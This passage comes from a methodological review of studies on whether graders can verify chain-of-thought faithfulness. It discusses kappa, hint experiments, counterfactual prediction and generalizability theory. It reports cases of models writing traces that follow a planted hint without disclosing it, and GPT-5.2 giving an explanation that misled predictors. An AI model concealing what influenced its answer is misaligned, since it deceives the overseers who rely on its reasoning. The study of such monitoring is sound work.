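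where reliability is the share of the variation that would remain if each rating were replaced by the average that the step would get from a large number of readers. The rule assumes that individual readers' errors are unrelated to the effect of unlearning. If the measured effect of unlearning is noisy as well, the right-hand side also includes the square root of its reliability.

The table shows what the two correlations would be without noise in the ratings, for several possible reliabilities.

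| Reliability of one rating | Observed 0.15 becomes | Observed 0.27 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.85 |

Chance-corrected agreement was between 0.46 and 0.82 in the studies of soundness described earlier. If these ratings were about as reliable, noise lowered the correlations only a little, and the true values are at most about 0.22 and 0.40. For the true correlation to be a strong 0.7 when the observed one is 0.15, reliability would have to be below 0.05, which is implausible for graduate students with written guidelines and examples.

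The small sample is a bigger source of uncertainty. With 100 steps, a correlation of 0.15 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.05 to 0.34. For a correlation of 0.27 with the remaining 80 steps, the interval is 0.05 to 0.46. Correcting for attenuation widens these intervals by the same factor as it raises the estimate. A second rating for each step would have let the researchers estimate the reliability.

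### Model judges do poorly at the same kind of task

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* comes closest to replicating these studies, but it uses model judges instead of people. It measures how much each step changes a model's chance of reaching its original answer. The researchers let the model continue 50 times from each point in a trace and counted how often it reached that answer. They called a step consequential if they could be confident that it changed the probability by more than 10 percentage points. Unlike the deletion key of Levy and colleagues, this measure concerns the final answer and allows for random variation.

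Steps that look alike can have very different effects. While working on a geometry problem, a model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, and the probability did not change. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. This led it to a wrong sign, and the probability rose from about 52% to 94%. A reader who saw only these two ordinary self-checks would have little reason to treat them differently.

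Fewer than 2% of the steps in the main experiment were consequential. The researchers scored judges by average precision, which is high when most of the steps a judge ranks first are consequential. Random ranking scores about 0.02. Even a perfect judge would score only about 0.5 to 0.6, because labels based on 50 continuations are noisy. The researchers estimated this ceiling by using half of the continuations to predict labels based on the other half. Comparing a judge's score with the ceiling, like correcting for attenuation, avoids blaming the judge for noise in the labels.

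The best judge without special training scored about one ninth of the ceiling. Models trained on the task reached 0.28 to 0.30 for traces that ended in a wrong answer, but 0.065 to 0.10 for traces that ended in a right one. The better result on wrong answers may partly reflect an easy pattern, since the consequential step in those traces is often the one that gives the answer.

Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge which steps someone could remove without losing the correct answer. It was right at most 60% of the time, where chance is 50%. Classifiers that used the reasoning model's internal activations reached at least 80%. They had some advantage because the labels came from a method that also used the model's internals, although the researchers ran a control with other labels.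 Classifiers trained on the text alone scored between the two. This is mildly encouraging for human readers, because it suggests that the text contains clues that an untrained judge misses but people might learn to use with training.

*ReasoningFlow* comes closest to combining high human agreement with a causal measure. Its graders marked how the parts of a trace relate to one another and reached an alpha above 0.8. The paper compares such links with the influence of earlier steps on later ones, measured by hiding an earlier step from the model and recording how much its predictions for the words of a later step change. The links did not align with this measure. The two were positively correlated, but mainly because of distance, since nearby steps are presumably more likely both to be linked and to influence each other. The graders did what their instructions required, which was to describe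 how the text fits together, but their high alpha is not evidence that the links show what influenced the model.

### Can readers predict what the model will do next?

Another way to test a reader's understanding is to change the question and have the reader predict the model's new answer. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) calls this counterfactual simulation. Before predicting, the reader sees the original question, the model's answer and perhaps its explanation. Researchers can check the prediction by asking the model the altered question, so the test doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the explanation.

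In an early version of the test, *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) instructed people to judge what answer the explanation implied, and to use common knowledge only for what the explanation didn't cover. The researchers could then check whether the model gave the answer people expected. Comparing predictions made with and without the explanation helps show how much the explanation contributed, because a reader can often guess the answer from the question alone.

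In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) made this comparison with 28 student volunteers, who predicted GPT-4's yes-or-no answers, first without its explanations and then with them. Some explanations were chains of thought, and others were justifications the model wrote after answering. The table shows how often the predictions were right.

| How the researchers altered the question | Without explanation | With explanation |
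|---|---|---|
| Added background facts | 76% | 82% |
| Replaced a key term | 76% | 80% |
| Changed a word such as "all" or "some" | 82% | 84% |
| Reversed an assumption | 36% | 40% |
| Had GPT-4 write a related question | 46% | 47% |
| Had Llama 3.3 write one | 58% | 58% |
| Had GPT-3.5 write one | 56% | 54% |
| Overall | 61.4% | 63.4% |

Accuracy rose by two percentage points, while average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The improvement in accuracy is too small to distinguish from zero, though the paper calls it consistent. Even if each condition had 700 independent predictions, the margin of error on the difference would be about five points. The increase in confidence is much larger, but some of it could come from practice, since everyone saw the explanations second.

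Participants had the most trouble with questions that reversed an assumption in the original. One original question was whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley. GPT-4 answered no, because Oscars have the wrong shape and weight, are awards for acting and would probably get damaged. The altered question supposed that the Oscars had the size, shape and weight of bowling pins. Some of GPT-4's reasons now support a yes while others still support a no, so the explanation doesn't determine how it will answer. On questions of this type, participants did worse than chance with or without the explanation, which suggests that they shared a mistaken expectation about how the model would react.

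The participants' comments show how explanations can help or mislead. People predicted well when an explanation stated a criterion that also covered the new question, but some changed a correct prediction to a wrong one because of a persuasive detail. One participant noted that an explanation had compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, and wrongly inferred that the model would call police work dangerous.

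Hong and Roth also gave the task to two model judges, whose accuracy rose by about 15 and 30 percentage points with explanations. These gains are not comparable with the human one because the judges could decline to guess, which counted as an error, and they declined less often when given an explanation. When they guessed, their accuracy usually improved by only a few points. They also matched the human predictions only about 60% of the time, so they are poor substitutes for human readers.

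*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026), which also used models as predictors, reports the most favourable results for explanations. Five models predicted how each of 18 models, including some of the five, would answer 7,000 altered questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease. Explanations raised the predictors' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. These gains were 11% to 37% of the largest gain possible, a scale on which an improvement from 80% to 86% counts as 30%. The conclusions were the same when the predictors saw reasoning traces instead of explanations written for users.

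To test whether a model's explanations contained information specific to that model, Mayne and colleagues replaced them with explanations from other models that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations helped more in all five model families, which is evidence that they reveal something about the particular model. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with its own explanations and 31.7% with the replacements. But across the five families, the replacements provided 88% to 95% of the benefit, so most of the improvement came from information that another model could supply without knowing how the first had reached its answer.

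In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. The stated principle gave predictors good reason to expect the car to continue straight again, and they agreed because they all followed the same misleading explanation.

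## What kind of study would show that graders can verify traces?

To show that graders can verify traces, a study has to compare the graders' labels with each other and with an independent answer key, on the same traces. The studies described so far rarely measured both agreement and accuracy. *FaithCoT-Bench* has high kappas but no independent key, and Levy and colleagues had a key but reported no kappa.

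### Choosing the question and the traces

Suppose a team wants to know whether readers can tell that a hint changed a model's answer. The team first chooses a precise question for graders: "Would the model have given this answer if the prompt had not contained the hint?" This question is narrower than "Is the trace faithful?", but an experiment can answer it.

The team then runs the model on many multiple-choice questions, each 20 times with a hint and 20 times without. A question goes into the *influenced* group if the model picks the hinted option in at least 19 of the runs with the hint and at most one of the runs without it. It goes into the *comparison* group if the model picks that option in at least 19 of the runs with the hint and at least 19 of the runs without it. From each question the team takes one trace that follows the hint without mentioning it, until it has 150 in each group.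 With these thresholds, up to about 5% of the influenced labels could still be wrong.

Every prompt now contains a hint and every answer follows it, but a grader might still be able to tell the groups apart by other differences, most obviously how often their answers are correct. According to *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, 69% of the traces that people had labeled unfaithful in the released *FaithCoT-Bench* data ended in a wrong answer. If you pick one "unfaithful" and one "faithful" trace at random and guess that the one with the wrong answer is unfaithful, tossing a coin for ties, you will be right 70% of the time. If the hint study didn't balance correctness between the groups, a grader who knew the subject could score well in the same way, without noticing anything about the hint.

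The team can prevent this by using only hints that point to the correct option, so that all 300 answers are right. In one such trace from *Two Regimes*, Llama-3.1-8B had answered an algebra question with E, but when a hint pointed to the correct option, B, it wrote a coherent derivation of B and never mentioned the hint. The remaining difference is that the model couldn't solve the influenced questions by itself. The team should therefore match the groups on trace length and on how often other models solve the questions.

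Giving the model an answer and telling it to justify that answer would be simpler, but the resulting traces may be a poor substitute. *Two Regimes* found that classifiers trained on the model's internal activations, recorded while it wrote such traces, could not pick out the traces that people had called unfaithful, while classifiers trained on hinted traces could do so for some models and sources of questions.

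To test soundness, the team would plant an error in half of the traces and ask graders to name the faulty step. The rest of the design would stay the same.

### Grading without knowing the answer

The graders receive the 300 traces in random order, with the full prompts. They don't know which group a trace belongs to or how large the groups are. Each grader labels the traces alone, and the team calculates kappa from these labels before anyone discusses a case.

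In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, Davide and Collovà (2026) followed much of this procedure but graded answers instead of reasoning traces. They studied Minerva-7B, an Italian language model that sometimes repeats a falsehood from the prompt even though its activations also contain the truth. In 25 such cases, they removed the component of the activations associated with the false name and let the model answer again. As a control, they removed a random component instead. Two people judged whether each new answer was corrected, without knowing which component had been removed.

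Before reconciling their labels, the two people agreed on 84% of the 25 answers from the real treatment (κ = 0.68). One counted 13 corrections and the other 11. These figures imply that both saw a correction in 10 answers, neither did in 11, and they disagreed about 4. On a finer scale with five labels, they agreed on 68% (κ = 0.54), so Davide and Collovà based their conclusions on the simpler distinction. After reconciliation they counted 11 corrections, compared with none in the control.

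An earlier round, with a language model as one of the two graders, produced a higher kappa of 0.76. Davide and Collovà replaced the model because it had never used two of the five labels, and they published the lower figure, 0.68. With only 25 answers, that figure has a margin of error of nearly 0.3 either way, but readers can tell exactly what it measures.

### High agreement and almost no detection

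In a hypothetical result for the hint study, a typical grader on one team flags 30 of the 150 influenced traces and 27 of the 150 comparison traces. Kappa between graders is 0.80. The table compares this team with another whose graders detect the hint's influence fairly well and make independent mistakes.

| | Consistent team | Accurate team |
|---|---|---|
| Influenced traces flagged | 30 of 150 | 120 of 150 |
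| Comparison traces flagged | 27 of 150 | 15 of 150 |
| Sensitivity | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Specificity | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| κ between graders | 0.80 | 0.49 |

A reader who saw only the kappas would choose the wrong team. The consistent team's grading is highly reproducible. Each grader flags 57 traces, and any two graders have about 48 of them in common, compared with 11 if they had flagged at random. But they flag 20% of the influenced traces and 18% of the others, and 51% of their labels are correct, compared with an expected 50% from tossing a coin for each trace.

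The specificity of 0.82 is not by itself evidence of skill. A grader who ignored the traces and flagged 18% of them at random would have the same specificity and a sensitivity of 0.18. A skilled grader's sensitivity would exceed the false-alarm rate. Here the difference is two percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −7 to +11.

The team can also check where the agreement comes from by calculating kappa within each group. If two graders each flag 30 of the 150 influenced traces, and 25 of those are the same, kappa within that group is 0.79. An ability to detect the hint's influence can't explain this agreement, because all 150 traces have the same correct label. The graders must be responding to something else in the text, perhaps an abrupt sentence or a skipped step. On the accurate team, kappa within each group would be about zero.

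Collecting more labels can make a tiny difference look like strong evidence. If 25 graders with the consistent team's habits each labelled all 300 traces, the two-point difference would be statistically significant in a test that treated the 7,500 labels as independent. But the true margin of error would still be about eight points, because the graders would mostly give the same labels as one another. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found the same problem with ten model judges that compared pairs of responses. In 28% of samples, the result was significant in a test that counted every vote separately but not in one that counted each pair once.

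Even careful graders might detect poorly. *Thought Branches* (2025) points out that a hint could cause plainly illogical reasoning or act as a slight bias that builds up mostly silently. If it usually acts as a slight bias, readers may have little to find. Because the team knows the right labels, it could tell graders the answers for half of the traces and retest them on the other half to see whether there are clues people can learn.

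### What would more graders or more traces gain?

Kappa combines every kind of disagreement into one number. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, splits the variation in scores by source, so a team can see which part of the design to improve.

Suppose graders give each trace a faithfulness score from 0 to 10, and the team wants to compare the models that wrote the traces. A pilot study gives these estimates:

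| Source of variation | Variance |
|---|---|
| Source models: some get higher scores on average | 0.20 |
| Traces by the same model | 2.40 |
| Graders: some are stricter | 0.30 |
| Model × grader: a grader favours a particular model | 0.10 |
| Trace × grader, plus random noise | 1.20 |

A grader's general strictness cancels out if the same people score every model. With T traces per model and R graders who each score all of them, the remaining error in a model's average is

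error = 2.40/T + 0.10/R + 1.20/(T × R)

The generalizability coefficient is the share of the variance in these averages that comes from real differences in how the models score:

G = 0.20 / (0.20 + error)

Now suppose the team can afford 240 labels per model.

| Traces per model | Graders | Error | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | 1 | 0.115 | 0.63 |
| 120 | 2 | 0.075 | 0.73 |
| 80 | 3 | 0.068 | 0.75 |
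| 30 | 8 | 0.098 | 0.67 |

Using a single grader gives the lowest G, even with 240 traces. Adding traces cannot reduce the model × grader term, so G with one grader cannot exceed 0.20/0.30, or 0.67.

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, used 350,000 judgments to measure this ceiling for language models that grade other models' responses. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions for chatbots, the ceiling for a single judge from a panel of six current models was 0.798, so no number of questions would bring one judge to 0.80, a common target. In a comparison on the same questions, replacing a generic rubric with MT-Bench's own instructions, scale and reference answers cut the number of judges needed from 18 to 3.

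The best split between items and labels per item depends on the task. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues) found that more labels per item gave more reliable comparisons than more items, often with more than ten labels per item. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends running a small pilot to find the main sources of variation before fixing the design. In that paper's applications, the largest source was most often the choice of judge.

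If the purpose is to grade individual traces, adding more traces does not make any one score more reliable, but adding graders does. With the same variances and R graders, G for comparing traces by one model is 2.40/(2.40 + 1.20/R), which rises from 0.67 with one grader to 0.94 with eight.

That improvement can do almost no good if the graders share an error. Suppose they all reward polished writing, and that polish accounts for 2.30 of the 2.40 variance between traces, faithfulness accounts for the other 0.10, and the two are unrelated. The correlation between the average score and faithfulness is √(0.10/2.40) × √G. It rises from 0.17 with one grader to 0.20 with eight, and would still be 0.20 with a thousand. In generalizability theory, polish counts as a real difference between traces because every grader responds to it.

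The team could give graders a plain and a polished version of each trace, with the same reasoning in both, and measure how much of the variation in grades comes from writing style. Swapping the order of two responses exposes position bias in the same way.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimates how much independent information a panel provides when its members make the same mistakes:

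effective number of graders = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of graders and φ is the average correlation between their errors. Nine language models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, and Kohli compared their labels with the majority view of 100 people. The average φ was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.2 independent ones. They were right 72.0% of the time by majority vote, about the same as the best single judge. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%.

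On the consistent team in the hint study, φ is 0.88. Ten such graders are worth about 1.1.

### Do faithfulness ratings measure something other than plausibility?

In 1959, Campbell and Fiske proposed the multitrait-multimethod matrix, a way to check whether graders are confusing two properties, which the Stanford AIMS Lab chapter describes. Researchers measure several properties, each by several methods, and compare the correlations. Measurements of the same property by different methods should correlate well, and better than measurements of different properties by the same method. Otherwise the scores may mostly reflect the method.

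One group of graders would rate the traces for faithfulness and a separate group would rate them for plausibility, so that no grader's general impression of a trace could affect both ratings. The intervention measures faithfulness in a different way, at least for the hint's influence. If the faithfulness ratings are valid for this purpose, they should correlate more strongly with the intervention result than with the plausibility ratings.

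Suppose the ratings of faithfulness correlate at 0.30 with the intervention result, which looks like modest skill. But they correlate at 0.75 with the plausibility ratings, and the plausibility ratings correlate at 0.35 with the intervention. Holding plausibility fixed, the correlation between faithfulness ratings and the intervention is

(0.30 − 0.75 × 0.35) / √((1 − 0.75²)(1 − 0.35²)) = 0.06

The faithfulness ratings then add almost nothing to the plausibility ratings. The team would learn that convincing traces are somewhat less likely to hide the hint's influence, but not that people can judge faithfulness separately from plausibility. A full matrix would also include a second measure of plausibility, such as how often readers accept the model's answer after reading the trace.

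*Two Regimes* allows a rough version of this check on the *FaithCoT-Bench* labels, with correctness in place of plausibility. The labels clearly follow correctness. But they conflict with a test that removes one step at a time and measures the effect on the answer, which found that the traces people called unfaithful depended *more* on their steps. The graders may not be wrong, because a model that really solved a problem can often restore a deleted step. The test also gave results in the wrong direction on traces where a hint had changed the answer.

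### When more than one label is defensible

Some disagreements between graders have no right answer. For example, the traces described earlier mention a professor's suggestion but credit the model's own analysis, and graders could reasonably label them either "disclosed" or "undisclosed". Forcing graders to agree on one label hides this ambiguity.

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compares the usual forced choice, in which graders pick one label, with a *response set*, in which they select every label they consider reasonable. Suppose 70 of 100 graders choose "disclosed" for each of two traces. For the first trace, those 70 think only "disclosed" is right, and the other 30 think only "undisclosed" is. For the second, all 100 find both labels reasonable, and 70 happen to prefer "disclosed". The forced choices are the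 same for both traces, but the graders disagree about which labels are reasonable only for the first. Guerdan and colleagues prove that even graders who make no mistakes cannot convey this difference unless the task has an option for it, such as "both labels are reasonable".

Such an option can also save money. In the paper's simulations, one rating per item with a complete set of options was as useful for choosing a model judge as three ratings per item with an incomplete set. The final version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, covers 11 rating tasks and nine language models. Validation with forced choices sometimes selected a judge that performed up to 31% worse than the one selected with response sets.

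A majority label loses information even without ambiguity of this kind. Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks* gives two examples that both have the majority label "toxic", though the majority is much clearer in one of them. Publishing every grader's label preserves this difference.

The hint study should offer graders "can't tell" rather than "both", because the question isn't ambiguous. Whether the model would have chosen B without the hint is a matter of fact, even if nobody can determine it from the trace. Graders could use "can't tell" to avoid every hard case, so the team should report how often they chose it and calculate sensitivity twice, once excluding those traces and once counting them as missed.

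### Cost and the missing criterion

If five people spend four minutes on each of the 300 traces, the grading takes 100 hours. A pilot with two graders and 30 traces from each group takes only eight hours. Its margin of error would be about 20 percentage points, which is enough to distinguish the accurate team from the consistent one. A team could therefore run the pilot first to find out whether a larger study is worthwhile. Suitable traces may be easy to get, because *Two Regimes* assembled 898 in which a hint had changed the answer, along with 2,379 genuine ones for comparison.

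An analysis that ignores who graded what can make a small study look sufficient when it is not. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, examined social media comments rated in batches of 20, with the same people rating every comment in a batch. Their simulation needed 500 labels to distinguish two artificial systems by accuracy when it ignored the batches, and 2,500 when it kept each batch's raters together. A study should therefore publish every label with an anonymous identifier for its grader.

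Even with unlimited funding, a study would lack a full criterion for faithfulness. The hint experiment shows only whether one hint affected the answer. A trace in the comparison group could still be unfaithful for another reason, such as the model having memorized the answer and invented the derivation. A grader who flagged that trace would be right, but the study would count the flag as a false alarm.

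Other interventions would broaden the evidence, but the team should report sensitivity and specificity separately for each, because different interventions can give conflicting results for the same trace.
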